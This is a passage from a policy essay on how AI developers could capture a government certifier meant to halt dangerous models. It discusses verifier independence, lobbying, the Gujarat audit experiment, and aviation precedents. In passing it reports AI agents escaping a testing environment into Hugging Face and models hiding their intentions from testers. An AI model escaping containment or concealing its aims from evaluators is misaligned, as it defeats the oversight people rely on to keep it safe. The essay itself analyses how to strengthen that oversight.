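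Private verifiers could supply some of the expertise that the government lacks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for drawing on the skills, capacity and competitive incentives of industry specialists while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. But each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Competition makes verifiers more rigorous only if developers want rigour, and a developer with a dangerous model may not want a rigorous verifier.

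The bill is stricter about the auditors that large developers must also hire every year to check that they have followed their own safety plans. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The section on IVOs contains no such rule and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write, which must cover an IVO's funding, staff and leadership.

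An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and loses the licence if a change compromises that independence. It is unclear how a company that earns all its income from AI developers could pass this test. A ban on tying pay to results wouldn't remove the financial dependence, because a displeased developer could pay the agreed fee and hire a more lenient IVO next time. An IVO with three clients paying equal fees would then lose a third of its income.

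Injured people would find it very hard to sue an IVO that missed a catastrophe, because they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might enter the business without this protection, but it leaves loss of the licence as the main threat to a careless IVO. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. This rule is sensible, but the lack of safeguards might be discovered only after a disaster.

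The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent IVOs are and what threatens their independence. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law. Developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on work, so the GAO would probably have no compulsory assessments to study by then.

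### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence about auditors who depend on their clients comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Plants could still reportedly buy a report for $200 to $300, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

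With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
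- A central fund, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of auditors about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors had set most of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

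| System | Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully on the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement can't have come only from recruiting more honest firms.

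The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

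The size of the reduction is uncertain, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure what each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomly assigned it. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them would do less good if lenient auditors still won more business.

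### Could the same rules work for AI?

Commerce could assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a levy on the industry. Congress would have to change the July bill, which lets developers choose their IVOs and does not provide for such a levy. Assignments should probably last several years, because an IVO needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for complicated businesses such as financial auditing.

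The bill already allows something like the engineers' checks, because the Under Secretary may demand another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. It would make sense to use this power on a random sample of each IVO's work and to have a different IVO do the new assessment, which the bill does not require.

AI assessments are harder to check than measurements of chimney emissions. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen and get much the same result. But two honest teams might disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions, so a bonus for accuracy would be difficult to calculate. There might also be only three or four IVOs, few enough for a developer to court them all. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the reports, so a truthful IVO would achieve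 much less if the Secretary ignored its referrals.

The government also has to decide what to pay verifiers for. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model in which private regulators decide whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see this before deciding how careful to be. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly, because a good regulator makes companies behave and then earns nothing. Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators every time, unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

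This only works if the government can find what verifiers miss. Suppose the fee is $3 million, good testing costs $1 million more than poor testing, and companies are careless whenever the testing is poor. A good verifier keeps $2 million. If a poor one loses its fee whenever the government discovers a miss, poor testing pays better as long as the government discovers fewer than a third of the misses. A testing centre with CAISSI's budget might well discover fewer than that.

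### An industry-funded standards body

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry fund a single testing body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) likens the body to FINRA, the self-regulator that American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing models in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with the involvement of the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

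An industry-funded body is attractive when the government's own testing centre is so short of money. It could offer salaries that the civil service can't, and it wouldn't have to wait for Congress to vote it more money. A requirement that covered every developer would also stop a careless company from gaining by skipping the tests. Nguyen and colleagues think such a body could be a reasonable answer to a coordination problem.

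They worry most about evaluators' independence, and compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the issuers who paid the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to protect its independence by giving public governors more seats than industry representatives, but those governors may acquire conflicts of interest over time.

The small number of AI developers makes this dependence worse. FINRA has around 3,000 member firms, so it can usually displease one without risking much of its income, but an AI body might get most of its income from two or three companies. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that a compulsory levy would solve this problem, because the researchers raised the money themselves rather than taking it from the plants.

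Nguyen and colleagues propose that only money from outside the industry should pay for deciding what counts as safe, while developers fund shared testing equipment. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, perhaps with the research organisation RAND covering national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology covering civil rights. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

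Tying money to access seems to be the most useful part for a certifier. A review 30 days before release would come too late for a model that had already escaped during internal use. Letting developers fund the equipment is riskier, but acceptable if outsiders can inspect and change the tests. Finding the non-industry money is harder. If it came from Congress, the body that decides what "safe" means could end up as poorly funded as CAISI.

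Such a body should not also be the certifier, because it would then have to shut down the product of a company that might be paying a third of its staff. The plan Nguyen and colleagues describe covers testing before release, so an official would still need the power to stop a model already in use.

### Cultural capture

Officials can also come to see risks as the industry does without depending on it for money or equipment. The legal scholar James Kwak developed this idea, which he calls cultural capture. In his chapter *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), he argued that the financial sector won over American regulators partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public.

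According to ProMarket's summary of the three mechanisms he identified, regulators are more easily persuaded by people they regard as members of their own group, by people of higher status, and by people they know socially. All three could operate in AI. A tester might have studied with a developer's engineers, admire its chief scientist, and share a house with two of its employees. If the company called an alarming result a harmless bug, the tester might accept that explanation more readily than if it came from a stranger.

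It is hard to know which way this would push a certifier. Many people who work on AI safety, at developers and elsewhere, strongly fear catastrophe. A tester who identified with a company's worried safety staff might want to declare an emergency too soon, while one who identified with its executives might wait too long.

Shared beliefs alone do not show capture in the sense used here, which requires the industry to act. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) includes such action in its description of cultural capture, since the industry cultivates social relationships and advantages of status. A developer might do this by sending its most admired researcher to every meeting with the certifier, or by inviting testers to exclusive retreats. If a tester and an engineer simply became friends at university, their friendship could bias a decision without being capture.

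Kwak concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions have many causes and data on officials' social lives is scarce. An AI certifier could test for some of it directly. It could give its staff transcripts of known escapes, each with the same false explanation, and randomly attribute the explanation to a famous researcher at a developer or to an unknown contractor. If staff accepted the famous researcher's version more often, status would be distorting their judgement. The explanation needs to be false because in real cases the famous researcher may be right more often, which would make it sensible to trust them more.

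This would show only that staff were susceptible. Proving capture in a real case would require evidence of something the developer did, such as an internal message about choosing a tester's old friend to deliver the reassurance, and some sign that the reassurance changed the decision. A second team could provide that sign by judging the same logs without knowing which company they came from or what the company had said about them. If the second team saw an emergency and the first did not, the certifier would have good reason to check who had been talking to the first team.

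## Lobbying over the law and over the decision itself

A developer can bypass the certifier's staff by influencing the people who write the law or the officials who can overrule the staff. Before an emergency, the developer can lobby Congress over what counts as one, how much damage an emergency must threaten, which companies are exempt, and how strong the evidence has to be. It can also lobby over appointments and budgets. Once a referral reaches the Secretary of Commerce, the developer may have only hours or days to lobby the Secretary, the President, or anyone who can alarm them about the economy.

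Lobbying over the law is probably worth more to a company than lobbying over a single decision. A favourable definition of an emergency helps the company in every later case and can stop even an honest certifier from acting.

### Ten words in a definition

A developer could block some declarations by getting Congress to delete ten words from the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that would make the Secretary the certifier. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only "if such model did not materially contribute to the harm". The exclusion is sensible as written, because a chatbot's developer shouldn't face an emergency order if a hospital's computers crash while the chatbot happens to be running on them.

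Without those ten words, the exclusion would cover any harm a model caused in combination with other software. AI agents do almost everything through other software, such as web browsers and email programs. If an agent were about to shut down a power grid, its developer could argue that the harm would come from the agent combined with the grid's control software. On that reading, the shutdown would not count as a catastrophic risk, and the Secretary would have no power to act.

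This deletion is hypothetical, and a court might well reject such an absurd reading of the law. But the Secretary's lawyers would have to worry about that reading before issuing an order. More evidence of danger wouldn't help them, because the argument would be about what the law covers. The deletion would also be easy to miss, since the bill would still list cyberattacks among the dangers it addresses.

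Developers could keep lobbying after the bill became law. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary for AI Security could raise that threshold by regulation, which would exempt some models from emergency orders. The Under Secretary would have to consider an increase at least every two years, giving developers a regular chance to ask for one. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold, so if better training methods made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could extend the emergency power to them. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so a company that wanted a sympathetic appointee might need to persuade only the Secretary.

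### What policy experts feared

The AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) worried most about companies shaping what lawmakers think the problem is. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The six that came up most often, out of 15, are listed below with hypothetical examples for a certifier.

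| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 | How a developer might use it against a certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuade Congress that an emergency power would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet privately with the members who are drafting the definitions |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund the university labs whose research the certifier relies on |
| Information management | 9 | Publish reassuring test results and withhold worrying ones |
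| Status | 7 | Send a famous chief executive to say the danger is exaggerated |
| Media capture | 7 | Encourage coverage that treats every warning as hype |

Only one expert mentioned procedural obstruction (delaying or disrupting an official process), and only one mentioned information overload. Both could matter much more to a certifier than those counts suggest. In early 2024 the United States had no rules for general-purpose AI, so companies had few official processes to obstruct.

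Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. A majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. The counts measure how many experts considered a mechanism important, not how much it changes policy. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are often much less supportive in private, so a company's lobbyists may take a different position from its published one.

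### What newspapers can show

Press coverage is a weaker guide to lobbying because the results depend heavily on which articles are chosen. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories.

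The readers also found the mechanisms hard to identify. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

Some of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture in the sense used here. One of the most common was disregard for existing laws, such as copyright and privacy law, but a company can break the law without steering a regulator. Birhane and colleagues accept that their results can't show whether any mechanism changed a regulation. News reports also miss private phone calls that journalists don't hear about, and a developer trying to stop a declaration would probably rely on such calls.

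### Lobbying and election spending

Official filings show that developers are spending more on lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. For 2025, Anthropic also reported about $3 million, and Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, reported about $26 million.

These sums are tiny compared with the $8 billion in revenue that Anthropic could lose under a 45-day order covering all its products. They also cover subjects such as copyright and chip exports, so they don't show how much a company spent on emergency powers. The quarterly reports name the bills a company lobbied on and the agencies it contacted, but not the officials or the wording the company wanted. A filing that listed the FRONTIER Act would look the same whether the lobbyist had tried to delete those ten words or keep them.

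Developers and their investors spend far more on elections. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a frontier developer, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

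The two groups oppose each other, so only some of this money goes toward weakening the certifier. But the spending can influence even politicians who never meet a lobbyist. A member of Congress who is thinking of sponsoring a strong emergency power knows what happened to Bores and may decide to work on something else.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the bills

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act appeared. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the plan and comments on each provision. OpenAI wanted a permanent and better-funded federal testing centre, which would eventually be required to test the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release.

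| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The developer decides whether to release it | The Secretary may suspend its development, deployment or internal use |
| What if the government runs out of time? | The developer may release the model without penalty | A provisional order lapses |
| Which incidents must a developer report? | Those involving deployed models | Those involving any frontier model, deployed or not |
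| What happens to the federal testing centre? | It becomes permanent, and its head reports to a cabinet-level official | The bill doesn't mention it |

The second row would make the centre's budget a target for lobbying. If the centre missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the model could go on sale anyway. A developer could therefore get its models released on time by persuading Congress to keep the centre small. Khan suggests instead giving the centre a limited extension if it misses the deadline.

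The word "deployed" in the third row may also limit what a company has to report. The following month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment into Hugging Face. If the models involved had not yet been released, OpenAI's wording might not have required the company to report the escape. The blueprint does call for outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, but those would be periodic, and a certifier would need to hear about an escape within days.

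OpenAI did not get what it wanted on the most important point, because the July bill gives the Secretary the power to stop models, which the blueprint withheld from the testing centre. It also asked for a stronger testing centre than the bill provides, which suggests that it was not simply seeking a weak certifier. A less obvious danger is that the centre would design its tests together with the developers. Khan considers this the industry's most durable source of influence, because whoever designs the measurements largely decides what counts as dangerous. Developers could gain the same influence through the published test methods that the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to apply.

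Trade groups objected to parts of the bill that OpenAI had broadly accepted. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, said the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Two union leaders attacked the same draft as a giveaway to the AI industry.

The July bill kept IVO audits but required them of fewer companies. It raised the revenue threshold for frontier developers from $500 million in the June draft to $5 billion. The change may be a concession to lobbyists or an attempt to spare smaller companies, and there is no public evidence that NetChoice caused it. The very largest developers would still have to retain an IVO.

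### The pledge at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. They also agreed to guard against AI systems gaining access where they shouldn't (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

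The accord is a poor substitute for a certifier because its oversight ends with the companies' own boards, where an auditor's warning could stop. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, which might give such warnings a public audience if it had the right to see them. Whether that board resisted the industry would depend a lot on who chose its members.

The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the companies' commitments as voluntary and morally binding. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, so it provides no legal penalty for a company that breaks its word. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, which might cover a false claim to have passed an audit, but such cases take far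 too long to help in an emergency.

Companies have kept some earlier promises to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored them on eight commitments from 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The scores varied widely, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. They were based on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have lost marks.

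A voluntary accord can also make legislation seem less urgent. In 2024, some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that earlier voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. The Associated Press reported in October that investors and founders in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach (KQED, *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*). The administration already opposed most AI regulation, so their delight doesn't prove that they caused this approach. According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

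### Lobbying while a decision is pending

Under the July bill, the Secretary would normally have to warn a developer before issuing a provisional order. The company would then know it had to act quickly. It could appeal directly to the Secretary, as an aircraft manufacturer appealed to the Federal Aviation Administration in 1972, or bypass the Secretary and appeal to the President.

The biggest developers would have little trouble reaching the officials who decide. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia met White House officials on 4 August to discuss government reviews of new models, with no plan to publish the details (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). Brockman, who helped launch Leading the Future, stood with the President at the White House on 29 September.

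A company could also put pressure on the Secretary through the markets. If it told investors that the government was about to switch off its main product, its shares and those of its suppliers might fall before the Secretary had explained the danger. The Secretary would then get calls from worried banks, pension funds and members of Congress, many of whom had never spoken to the company.

Some of what these callers said would be useful. A model might be running in hospitals, where switching it off without warning could kill patients, and the Secretary ought to know that before deciding how broad an order should be. But the developer would have an incentive to exaggerate the harm a shutdown would do, and an inflated estimate can delay a declaration as much as bias does. The people at risk would not be calling, because they would not know about the decision.

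### Does lobbying supply expertise?

Defenders of lobbying usually argue that officials need to know what companies know. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially where companies have technical knowledge that the government lacks. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing where former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. A certifier would have to separate the two in much less time.

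Companies' formal submissions are less informative than this defence might suggest. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did.

This doesn't mean that businesses know less, because an engineer can explain how a model behaves without citing anything, and the study counted sources rather than judging how useful each comment was. The finding does suggest that companies are not overwhelming officials with evidence through public comments, and Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to capture. If companies instead share their most valuable knowledge with officials in private meetings, there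 is a good case for recording those meetings.

Disagreement between developers also offers some protection. According to Khan, eight days after OpenAI proposed a testing centre that couldn't block a release, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse one. An official who heard both would learn that the industry had no single view. But rivals may agree more once an order is pending, because each would know that it could be next. Each might prefer a high threshold for declaring an emergency, even if it would welcome a competitor's shutdown. A certifier should therefore ask competitors about specific technical claims rather than about whether to declare an emergency.

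### Recording and restricting contact

The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has no rule on private contact with the Secretary, and ordinary lobbying reports would arrive too late to help. They are due 20 days after the end of each quarter, so the public might not learn that a company had lobbied the Commerce Department on 1 October until 20 January, 111 days later. A provisional order would have lapsed by then. An executive who makes a single call to the Secretary doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

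The Federal Communications Commission already has a faster system. In many of its proceedings, anyone who makes an argument to its staff in private must file a summary, usually within two business days. It bans most such contact shortly before a vote. An AI certifier could log every contact about a referral from the day the referral arrived until the Secretary issued an order or declined to in writing. Congress could receive the log within two days, and the public could see it after the decision, once officials had removed anything that would help an attacker.

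A ban on private contact should cover the Secretary, the Under Secretary, White House staff, and anyone who approaches them on the developer's behalf. The developer's engineers should still be able to talk to the certifier's testers, who may need an answer within minutes, but those calls could be recorded. The developer could also send the Secretary written arguments at any hour, which would preserve its right to petition the government and let it correct a factual mistake before an order went out.

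American law already bans private contact about the merits of some formal agency hearings. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the ban applied even to the President and White House staff, in a case about a committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't say that the Secretary must decide its hearings solely on the record, so the existing ban might not apply to them. Those hearings also come after a provisional order, and a developer would most want to call the Secretary before that order is issued. Congress would need to write a separate rule that applied from the referral onward.

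Companies could get around even a good rule. A large customer or a friendly senator might call the Secretary unprompted or after a request that nobody could prove. Congress would also struggle to stop a President from discussing a referral with a cabinet member, though it could try to require a note that the conversation took place.

A log would still help investigators later. Suppose it recorded that testers recommended an order on Tuesday, the chief executive called on Wednesday, and the Secretary asked for more tests on Thursday. The chief executive might have pointed out a real flaw in the tests, so this sequence alone would not prove capture. But investigators could read what the chief executive had said and ask the testers whether it was true.

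## Aviation: the DC-10 cargo door and the Boeing 737 MAX

When an aircraft turns out to be dangerous, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order airlines to repair it or stop flying it. Such an order is much like a declaration of an AI emergency, because officials have to act on incomplete evidence, much of it from the manufacturer, and the order costs the manufacturer money. The FAA acted late in both cases below. A DC-10 crash killed 346 people in 1974, and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 also killed 346 in total.

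### The agreement over the DC-10

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches in flight. A door blew off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and the FAA ordered the company to fix the problem.

On 12 June 1972 another door came off, this time on an American Airlines flight at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure collapsed part of the cabin floor, which was dangerous because the pilots' control cables ran through it. The crew managed to land at Detroit and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* found that the latches had not engaged properly. The design had allowed the door to look closed when it wasn't.

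MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* describes the two changes the investigators recommended: a lock whose outside handle could not close unless the pins were fully engaged, and protection for the floor against a sudden loss of pressure. The FAA could have made both compulsory through an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey, and staff in its western region began preparing one.

The FAA's head, John Shaffer, then spoke to Jackson McGowen, who ran McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division. According to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019), they agreed that the problem didn't need a far-reaching directive. McDonnell Douglas would issue service bulletins, which are a manufacturer's advice to airlines. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* adds that the latch bulletin was not in the "alert" category, so airlines had less reason to treat it as urgent.

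| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | A cargo door blows off in certification tests |
| 12 June 1972 | A door comes off in flight near Windsor |
| Within 15 days | Shaffer and McGowen agree on service bulletins, and the FAA does not release its directive |
| 27 June 1972 | Dan Applegate, an engineer at a subcontractor, writes a memorandum warning of more failures |
| 28 February 1973 | The NTSB publishes its report on the Windsor accident |
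| 3 March 1974 | A Turkish Airlines DC-10 crashes near Paris, killing 346 people |
| 6 March 1974 | The FAA issues a binding directive on the door |

Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, which built the DC-10's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas. His memo predicted that cargo doors would come open again over the next twenty years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning on, partly because the company might have had to pay for the changes. The FAA therefore never saw the clearest prediction of the Paris crash, although its own staff already had enough evidence to want a directive.

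The Paris crash followed the sequence that Applegate had feared. The door blew out, the floor collapsed, and the pilots lost control. The aircraft had left the factory without one of the modifications in the bulletins, though McDonnell Douglas's records showed the work as done. A directive might not have exposed that false record, so it might not have prevented the crash.

It would probably have brought closer checking. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) quotes the FAA as saying, after the crash, that the door modifications were under an "immediate" programme of regulatory surveillance. The FAA could have started that programme 21 months earlier.

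Of the cases in this section, the agreement between Shaffer and McGowen looks most like capture of an emergency decision. FAA staff and outside investigators both thought the public needed a compulsory fix. The manufacturer offered a voluntary one, which would attract less attention from customers, and the staff's order was dropped after a private conversation. Shaffer may have honestly expected bulletins to get the doors repaired just as fast, but that is hard to tell without a proper record of the conversation.

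### How Boeing came to certify its own work

The 737 MAX case began with the approval of the aircraft's design. American law lets the FAA delegate parts of certification to qualified private organisations. At Boeing, some employees, called authorised representatives, checked their colleagues' work on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office near Seattle decided which approvals to keep for itself and supervised the rest.

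The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes delegation as common practice around the world. Delegation gives a regulator access to far more engineers than it could employ. According to the review, even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved.

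The FAA was not involved closely enough with the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that the FAA's Boeing office may have had too few specialists and that some of its engineers knew little about key parts of the aircraft. The office also had to certify some of Boeing's work while supervising Boeing's certification of the rest.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed more than 520 people in its delegation programme. Of the authorised representatives who replied, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. A whistleblower disclosed the survey, which appears in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, instead cited another result from the survey, that 97% of employees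 understood how to report undue pressure.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a single sensor. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could do this repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise the nose.

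Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system. In 2016 the company gave it much more power to move the stabiliser, but did not submit certification documents explaining the change. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but not key certification engineers or the officials who decided how much training pilots would need.

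The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, according to Insurance Journal (2020), but late in the process it delegated final approval back to Boeing. The FAA's certification engineers examined the system in detail only after the first crash.

In late 2012 a Boeing pilot flying a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would react to this kind of fault within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that it could find no record of sharing the result with the FAA.

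Pilots knew less about MCAS than the regulator did. Boeing removed it from the draft flight manual, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that this left the FAA's training board unable to properly judge what pilots needed to learn. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training.

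### Between the two crashes

The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa 132 days later. The table, drawn mostly from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's account, shows what the FAA learned and what it did.

| Date | What the FAA learned | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
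| 29 October to 7 November 2018 | Lion Air 610 crashed, killing 189 people; one faulty sensor could push the nose down repeatedly | Ordered airlines to tell pilots which existing procedure to use, without mentioning MCAS |
| 3 to 11 December 2018 | Its own staff estimated more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's life without a fix | Let the MAX fly while Boeing redesigned the software |
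| 17 December 2018 | Boeing listed safety analyses of MCAS that it had not done or not updated | Began a review in January, whose February draft found no breach of the rules |
| 10 and 11 March 2019 | Ethiopian 302 crashed, killing 157 people; China grounded the MAX | Told other countries that it had no data to justify action |
| 12 March 2019 | European regulators grounded the MAX; an FAA engineer drafted a new risk estimate | Said that its review gave "no basis" for a grounding |
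| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounded the MAX; Boeing showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways | Grounded the MAX at 3 p.m. |

The November directive was a weaker kind of declaration. The FAA acknowledged a danger and issued a binding order, but the order only reminded pilots of a procedure. FAA officials removed a reference to MCAS from the draft, so pilots learned the symptoms of the fault but not the name of the system that caused it.

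Boeing's promise of a repair also made grounding the MAX seem less necessary. On 27 November Boeing told the union for American Airlines pilots that new software might take about six weeks. By March Boeing was aiming to finish the software by 12 April, according to Insurance Journal, while the FAA expected it in July. The FAA did not let the MAX fly again until November 2020. The FRONTIER Act would normally give an AI developer a chance to fix a problem before the Secretary of Commerce issued an order, and the developer could delay the order in much the same way.

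### The estimate of 15 crashes

FAA staff finished their risk estimate on 3 December 2018. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years with no change to MCAS, and allowed for the effect of the November directive. They predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years.

The FAA planned to have the MAX's software repaired, so it had to decide whether the aircraft could fly for another eight months, not 30 years. This makes the case for grounding the MAX less overwhelming than it sounds. If the 15 crashes are spread evenly over all the years that 4,800 aircraft would fly, and an average of about 400 were flying until July, the chance of another crash before the repair was roughly 3%.

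To reach that figure, the FAA's staff assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. The number of crashes rises in proportion to the failure rate, so it would double if two pilots in 100 failed.

| Share of crews who fail to respond properly | Approximate chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% |
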